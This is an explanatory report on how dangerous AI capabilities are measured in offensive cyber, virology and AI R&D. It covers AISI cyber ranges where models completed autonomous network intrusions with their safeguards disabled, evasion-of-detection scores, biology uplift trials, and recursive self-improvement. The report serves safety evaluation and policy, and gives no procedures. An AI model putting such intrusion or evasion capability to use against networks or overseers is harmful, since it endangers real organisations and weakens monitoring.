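Lyptus Research, a small Australian nonprofit, independently estimated how fast AI's offensive cyber capabilities are growing, using METR's method, 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had an even chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours.

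Lyptus's horizons are hard to compare with AISI's because Lyptus used a 50% success rate, different tasks and a limit of 2 million tokens. Its doubling time of 5.7 months is easier to compare, and implies growth of about 4.3 times a year, somewhat slower than AISI's 5.9 times. Both groups found that progress sped up around 2024. Neither estimate includes the jump in spring 2026.

Lyptus also found that raising the token budget from 2 million to 10 million increased the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress. A cyber time horizon therefore means little if it is published without its token budget.

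In *Extending cyber task horizons*, an earlier stage of the same work, Peters (2025) cautioned that such plots can't establish when models will manage day-long attacks. But they give policymakers a trend line to start from, which more detailed benchmarks can supplement.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In a cyber range, the model gets an objective and a connection to a simulated network. It has to plan and carry out a whole attack, and work out for itself how to get from one machine to the next. An early mistake can waste hours of later work.

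In 2025, models were still poor at attacking simulated networks. On one early AISI network with nine flags, they increasingly captured the easiest of the first three flags but rarely the other two.

AISI then built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

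Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, but it took only a few weeks. AISI later reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, even the gap between 3 and 6 could easily be luck, so the results are better evidence that a model can complete the attack than of how often it will.

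Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and the older version of Mythos Preview both failed it, but they got stuck in the ordinary office network, before reaching the industrial equipment, so their failure showed little about their skill with such equipment. The newer Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges were easy targets. AISI had deliberately built a weak route into each, the model started with network access, and nobody was defending the ranges. Setting off an alarm had no consequences.

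### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it follows many standard defensive practices. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This time AISI didn't deliberately include an attack route, so a solver had to find an unintended one.

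The AI Security Institute published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that.

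| Range | Planted weak route | Model | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Mythos Preview (older version) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
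| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs is unlikely to have a true success rate below about 78%, though it may still fail sometimes. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than anything from the earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the mean US pay for information security analysts, $168 buys a little over two and a half hours of work. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted that with the five months AISI had spent on the range. The contrast doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed because, as Thesis9 points out, it compares passing a test with building one.

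AISI was also struck that the models, given only a goal, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This fits with GPT-6 Astra finding zero-day vulnerabilities during OpenAI's exploit-writing tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

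### How far the Zero Energy result extends

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't describe the versions released to the public.

A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold, so the result is weak evidence that a model can break into such a network from outside. The error matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, because models started inside those networks by design. Even with the extra access, Sol failed every time, so the range was not easy. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

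The more serious limit is that Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond, only automated protection on its machines. Irregular's tests of separate skills suggest that this matters. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, meaning avoiding detection. Evasion, which AISI's ranges leave out, had barely improved from GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

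The network differed from a real company's in other ways too. It was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder, since a larger and messier network gives an intruder more ways in.

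The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether a model can find and exploit a route through a carefully designed network by itself. A model can, at least when it starts with a foothold and no one is defending the network. AISI considers this result a minimum because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could each improve it. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

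### How far open-weight models trail

Companies can monitor the use of a model that runs on their own computers and can withdraw it, but they can do neither with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Access controls can therefore keep a dangerous skill out of general circulation only until open-weight models acquire it.

AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. The best open-weight model it tested in mid-2026 was GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on capture-the-flag tasks at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI summarizes the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September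 2025. Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months falls inside the newer range.

The longer lag on the range fits the idea that open models are worse at sustaining a long attack than at solving separate puzzles. But AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence, because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it plans poorly.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was further behind on The Last Ones but much cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Claude model. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, though more attempts won't help if the model lacks the skill for a step. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of either open model.

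AISI warns that the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in spring 2026. If a lag of 4 to 7 months held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would arrive between January and April 2027.

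## Virology troubleshooting tests

In the hacking tests, the model carried out the attack itself. In biology, a person has to do the laboratory work, and the model mostly gives advice. Written tests measure the quality of that advice, but not whether an untrained person can act on it. The evidence on that question is thinner and much less alarming.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by doing a job and seldom write down. A published laboratory method lists the steps, but it may leave out what a sample should look like halfway through, or which small mistake can cause a failed result. Biologists often learn such things by asking each other. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, an article by a virologist at the biosecurity nonprofit, this knowledge is found in lab meetings and hallway conversations instead of textbooks.

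Virology's dependence on tacit skills used to be reassuring, because someone could collect every relevant paper and still fail. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) lists tacit skills among the barriers that have limited dangerous expertise to a few hundred people from the top virology programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as probably one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat.

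An experienced colleague can put some of this know-how into words, for example by looking at a photograph of a failed experiment and naming the likely cause. A model could give the same advice, but the rest of the know-how is dexterity and a trained eye, which take practice. The remaining protection therefore depends on whether novices fail mainly for lack of advice or for lack of practice.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

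SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 to measure how well AI models troubleshoot virology experiments. Each question describes a practical problem in an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

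SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (almost six years on average), and 68 of them submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio removed any that they answered correctly. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

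To establish the expert baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from their stated areas of expertise, excluding any they had helped write or review. The virologists could use the internet. Matching questions to expertise makes this comparison fairer than most, since a specialist in one set of methods may know little about another.

The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. OpenAI says there were 36 experts, so o3 beat all but two of them.

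Earlier models also beat the median virologist, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. Nobody could have known this until the test existed, more than a year later.

### What a score of 22% means

The experts' average of 22% is low largely because the scoring is strict. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so blind guessing would earn about 6% at best.

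A simple model shows how harsh this is. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the judgments are independent, the chance of full credit on a question with n statements is

q^n

On questions with six statements, the virologists' score of 22.1% corresponds to judging each statement correctly about 78% of the time, and o3's 43.8% to about 87%. These figures are only illustrations, because real judgments aren't independent and the number of statements varies. But they suggest that a score can double with a modest improvement on each statement, from roughly one mistake in five to one in eight, so o3's score doesn't show that it knows twice as much virology as a virologist.

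SecureBio describes each correct answer as the consensus of a few virologists. It interprets the results to mean that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus, while models are surprisingly good at it. A model has learned from the writings of a whole field, so it may work a little like a poll of many specialists. SecureBio also found some questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the answer key. If the key is wrong on any of them, a perfect virologist would score below 100%.

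The 22% baseline comes from experts working alone, but people in laboratories solve problems together. SecureBio's author recalls taking pictures and notebook pages to several colleagues during a PhD. A group of virologists would presumably have scored higher, though the published figures don't show by how much.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models have extended the lead. The table combines SecureBio's results with the one OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

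| Model | Date of result | Score | Share of experts it beat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human virologists (average) | 2025 | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | Not reported |

In SecureBio's pre-release testing, GPT-5.5 became the second model to outscore every expert, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol outscored every expert on all four of the group's knowledge tests, which go beyond virology. OpenAI had turned off its biological content filters for both assessments.

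Astra refused to answer some questions. When OpenAI wants a cautious upper limit, it counts refusals as correct, which gives Astra 63.1%. The difference between this and its score with refusals counted as wrong implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding those questions, its score is about 60%.

Scores on this test have risen more slowly than scores on hacking tests. The best score in the table rose by 12 percentage points in the 17 months from o3 to Astra, while the best score on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks went from zero to about 73% in a year. All-or-nothing scoring and errors in the answer key may be holding the virology scores down. The models had already gained most of their lead over experts by the end of 2025.

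### Other comparisons with experts

The AI Security Institute has its own private tests, with more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models' scores were up to 60% higher than the experts', or roughly 61% of the available marks.

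The lead was larger on troubleshooting questions. The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, and every leading model that AISI tested outperformed the experts. Models did not beat experts until mid-2025 on troubleshooting questions that included images and that AISI had phrased as a novice would. Other language models graded the troubleshooting answers, and AISI acknowledges that checking such graders is still a problem.

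The models often beat experts in tests like these without being given answer options. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, whose laboratory trial appears below, cite a 2025 study by Justen as further evidence that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, troubleshooting and writing protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments).

Models don't beat experts on every test. In April 2025, AI Frontiers reported that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a test of common laboratory protocols, compared with 79% for the average expert. On the harder BioLP-bench, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. Both models came close to expert level, but in virology o3 scored about twice as high as experts.

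ProtocolQA is still difficult for the newest models when they have to write their own answers. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions without answer options and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. A score of 54% would place someone at the 80th percentile of that group, and Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. So a model that outperforms virologists on unusual problems in their own specialty is worse than a good biologist at spotting serious errors in ordinary protocols. Perhaps models benefit from having statements to judge, although AISI's open-ended results are evidence against that explanation. It may also be that broad knowledge helps on the virology test, while scientists who have used a common protocol for years notice what is wrong with it.

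OpenAI also has an unpublished set of 60 questions on tacit knowledge, which it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The baseline is the experts' most common answer to each question, which was correct 80% of the time. Astra scored 63.3% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as correct, so it apparently answered 38 questions correctly and declined to answer 16 fully. It got about 86% of the other 44 right, which is above the baseline, but the comparison assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the others.

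### Help for novices on paper

None of these tests measures uplift. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group that works without the model.

The uplift can be large on written tasks. The AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for a virology experiment. The odds of producing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). When success is common, an odds ratio overstates how much more likely one group is to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with a model.

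*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a similar result from a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but less accurate than the models working alone.

AISI also reports that novices in its laboratory studies can succeed at hard tasks when they have access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for this finding and no results for people without a model. The link between use and success could easily arise even if the model didn't help, since more motivated or capable participants may both ask more questions and do better work.

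### A randomized trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use AI models, they randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

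The participants worked on five tasks that together model a process for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff gave no technical help. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. These models included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists a few months earlier.

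The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the group with models did so, and five in the group without.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task (regular attenders only) | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

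A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large in the models' favor if the models had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The only result in the table that meets this standard excludes the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, so the comparison of all participants deserves more weight.

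Most of the other outcomes also favored the group with models. Its members succeeded more often at four of the five tasks and completed cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who drops out at an early step also misses all the later ones.

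Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish one.

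### What the trial could have detected

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and sized the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting such a difference.

Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. The null result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect that the researchers had planned for, but poor evidence against a smaller effect that would still worry a biosecurity official.

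Small improvements can also compound over a sequence of tasks. Participants with models were 1.25 times as likely to complete cell culture. If models had helped that much with each of the three core tasks, and the effects multiplied, the share completing all three would have nearly doubled, from 6.6% to about 13%. The trial probably would not have detected that increase either.

The trial also used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers noted that four frontier models came out during the trial, and proposed repeating such trials about every six months with several models at a time. This one cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and needed four people's full attention for over a year.

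A search for later laboratory trials found little to change this assessment. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI still said further laboratory studies might change what it called its precautionary conclusion that Astra could meaningfully help novices.

### Why good advice didn't produce good results

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, compares the tests to memorizing a driver's manual, which doesn't predict how well someone will drive. The comparison is apt but incomplete, because there were at least three separate problems.

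Novices may not know what to ask. Experts wrote the questions in the virology test, with the right technical terms and the relevant details. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter, describe them, and recognize a bad answer. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although images are often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. But participants who used models more weren't more likely to succeed at cell culture, which contradicts AISI's finding. This suggests that encouraging people to ask more wouldn't have helped much.

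The models explained cell culture well, but they also frequently recommended the wrong materials for another core task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Better prompting might have prevented some of these errors, but a model that reliably gave the right answer would have prevented more.

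Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some of the work is physical and easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less useful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

A weakness in the choice of test questions may also be part of the explanation. SecureBio says its test covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. But virologists were poor judges of how novices perform. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked virologists, biosecurity experts, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of the trial.

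| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only 17 virologists took part, so their exact ranking against the other groups is uncertain. Still, they expected almost a third of untrained people to succeed using only the internet. Experts who have forgotten how hard the basics are may write questions about the obstacles that stop experts, even though novices fail long before reaching those obstacles.

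### What people conclude from the evidence

AI Frontiers argues that publicly available models increase the risk of biological attack by orders of magnitude, because they give hundreds of millions of people skills that only a few hundred had. This argument assumes that access to a model gives a person the skills of a virologist. The trial is direct evidence against that assumption for novices using mid-2025 models. The article's claim that models help people who already work with viruses overcome practical problems is more defensible, and the trial didn't test it.

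The researcher who wrote for METR concludes that the risk from mid-2025 models was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. But trials may still underestimate what models can do outside them, because real users have more time to learn and other companies may build tools that make a model easier to use. The researcher also points out that low scores on written tests helped to rule out danger when models scored below experts, but models now outscore experts on most of these tests, and high scores can't confirm that a model is dangerous.

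Parry and colleagues found that the trial's results changed the forecasters' estimates only a little. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They expected a repeat with 2026 models to find that 7% of the group with models completed the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% completed the tasks with models and 5% without, they would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7%.

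Small changes like these seem about right. The trial is more relevant because it tested novices, but it had few successes and used old models. The written tests are precise and current, but may not measure what holds novices back. Together, they make it likely that models give better troubleshooting advice than individual specialists, and unlikely that the models of 2025 turned many beginners into competent virologists. They don't show how much the models of late 2026 can help a beginner.

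They also provide little evidence about people with some training, who may matter more. A graduate student in biology has practice that a novice lacks, can ask the kinds of questions in the virology test, and can recognize a nonsensical answer. In an informal assessment with no comparison group, SecureBio's own biologists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, although it still needed human judgment. Trained people are harder to recruit for a laboratory trial than students, and success at original research is harder to measure than completion of a standard task.

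Trained biologists would also benefit most from the same skill in ordinary work, but they were slow to adopt it. After the virology test, SecureBio asked some of the participating experts whether a model that matched them at such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they were not using such models in their work at the time.

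## AI research and development tasks

AI researchers, unlike biologists, have been quick to use models in their own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, about 40 times the average daily pay of a US computer research scientist. Test scores in AI research, unlike those in virology, can therefore be compared with what happens when experts use the models all day.

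### Why faster research is hazardous

AI R&D counts as a dangerous capability because it could make the others arrive sooner. If the pace of research doubles, a capability that would have arrived in two years arrives in one, which halves the time to prepare for it. Much of that preparation depends on people, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose work doesn't speed up when AI research does.

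A better AI model can also speed up the research that produces its successor, which then speeds up the research again. This process, called recursive self-improvement, won't necessarily accelerate, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work, and they need computing power to test their ideas. It accelerates only if models improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.

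Faster research could also help defenders. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an automated AI researcher could work on safety and help secure critical infrastructure. The benefit depends on how much of the extra research companies devote to this work.

### RE-Bench

In November 2024, METR published *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of models with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. One task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular use). Another was to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. A computer scored the results on a scale where 0 was the starting solution and 1 was a strong solution prepared in advance. Sixty-one experts made a total of 71 attempts, each lasting eight hours.

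With a total of two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours split across several attempts, of which only the best counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they made progress while the experts were still reading the code. But they gained less from additional time than the experts did. Whether models "beat experts" at AI research in 2024 therefore depended on the time limit.

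### Longer tasks and a shorter doubling time

METR later included RE-Bench's tasks in the suite it uses to measure time horizons. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months. Progress was soon faster than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. Those two models alone would imply a doubling time of about four months.

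By May 2026, the suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used longer tasks, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. The 3.6-month figure is also shorter than AISI's 4.7 months for hacking, though the two groups used different tasks and success rates.

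The new doubling time depends partly on METR's estimates of how long people would need for the longest tasks. If METR overestimated those times, its horizon estimates for the newest models are too long and its doubling time is too short. The update's title acknowledges that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

### Tasks that call for judgment

METR also added tasks that a computer can't easily score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

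The evaluation task is demanding because METR's staff design evaluations for a living and know what METR has already tried. METR rated the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design can presumably meet that bar without being one that METR would want to use.

One likely reason for the weakness is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer in seconds. A new research direction may take months to judge, and people may still disagree afterwards, so there is much less feedback to train on.

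The scoring method also affects results on ordinary coding tasks. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Code can pass every automatic test and still need more work before a colleague would accept it.

Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore little evidence of how soon models will be able to choose research directions well.

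### Doubts about the time-horizon chart

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Forecasters rely on it heavily, so flaws in its tasks can make their forecasts less reliable.

*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the chart because only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that determined the best models' horizons. Completing one or two more of them could make a model's horizon much longer. Most of these tasks were also hacking puzzles or machine learning problems, which AI companies specifically train their models on. On this view, the chart measures progress in the areas companies are working on, and progress elsewhere may be slower.

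In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. That made the estimates for recent models more precise, though 31 is still a small number. METR reports similar exponential trends in the other fields it has examined, though the time horizons differ.

The objection about training is a good reason not to use the chart to forecast AI's effect on work such as office administration, but a weaker reason to dismiss it as evidence about AI R&D. Machine learning engineering is a large part of AI R&D, and a model that became good at it through deliberate training can still do it well.

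A more serious doubt for AI R&D is whether clean test tasks resemble the same work inside a company. Naam found large gaps between horizons measured on benchmarks and those measured inside OpenAI and Google. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### Measuring the speed-up of individual people

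Researchers can measure a model's uplift, or how much it helps people, instead of what it can do alone. In early 2025, METR tested this with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. AI made the developers about 20% slower, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but by February 2026 the results had become unreliable. METR explained that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task had taken. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but its data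 were only very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates, which in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI helped. In a 2026 METR survey, engineers and researchers reported an average speed-up of around two times. METR describes surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a pilot of another method. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like one in RE-Bench. Those using Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

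No participant had to work without AI, so the design avoids the recruitment problem that undermined the developer trial. But because it compares two models, it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical goal, which is the kind of task models do best. Researchers who spend much of their time deciding what to try next would probably gain less from switching models.

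### Anthropic's figures for code and research

Anthropic has published figures on how much its staff rely on its models. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which reports on an Anthropic securities filing, puts the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level.

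A model can write 90% of a company's code without taking over 90% of the programming that people used to do. Suppose people at Anthropic still wrote as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote the rest. With total output up 45-fold, Claude's share would be about 98%, although it had replaced none of their work.

In September 2026, Anthropic also published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is more directly relevant, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The increase is more informative than the exact level, provided that the models' standards for "leading" work stayed the same.

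### Why lines of code overstate research progress

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), the lead author of the time-horizon paper, tried to work out what the figure implies for research. Research also requires reading, thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues, so more code helps only as far as code was the bottleneck. In the simplest version of Kwa's model,

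U = M^β

where U is the increase in a researcher's output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If they spent half their time coding, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

The simple version fixes how easily code can substitute for the rest of the work. Kwa's general version allows this to vary through a number σ. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else. When σ is high, extra code can replace other work, such as careful planning. If g is how many times faster a person codes with AI, then

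U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

By a mathematical coincidence, σ hardly matters when code output has grown about eightfold, but it matters a great deal at 45-fold. The table's first row gives Kwa's second-quarter results, and the second applies the same formulas to the third-quarter figure.

| Increase in code | Researcher output, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
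| 8 times | 2.75 times | 2.83 times | 2.91 times |
| 45 times | 3.7 times | 6.7 times | 12.2 times |

The larger figure is therefore much less informative about research, even if every new line of code is as good as the old ones.

The new code probably isn't as good, and AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, Kwa's central estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Adding the assumption that AI helps less with the most important code to the model gives an estimate of researcher output at 1.8 to 2.1 times its former level.

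People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Such code may be worth having, but it is worth much less per line than code they would have written anyway. Researchers may also program with AI too much because it can be fun.

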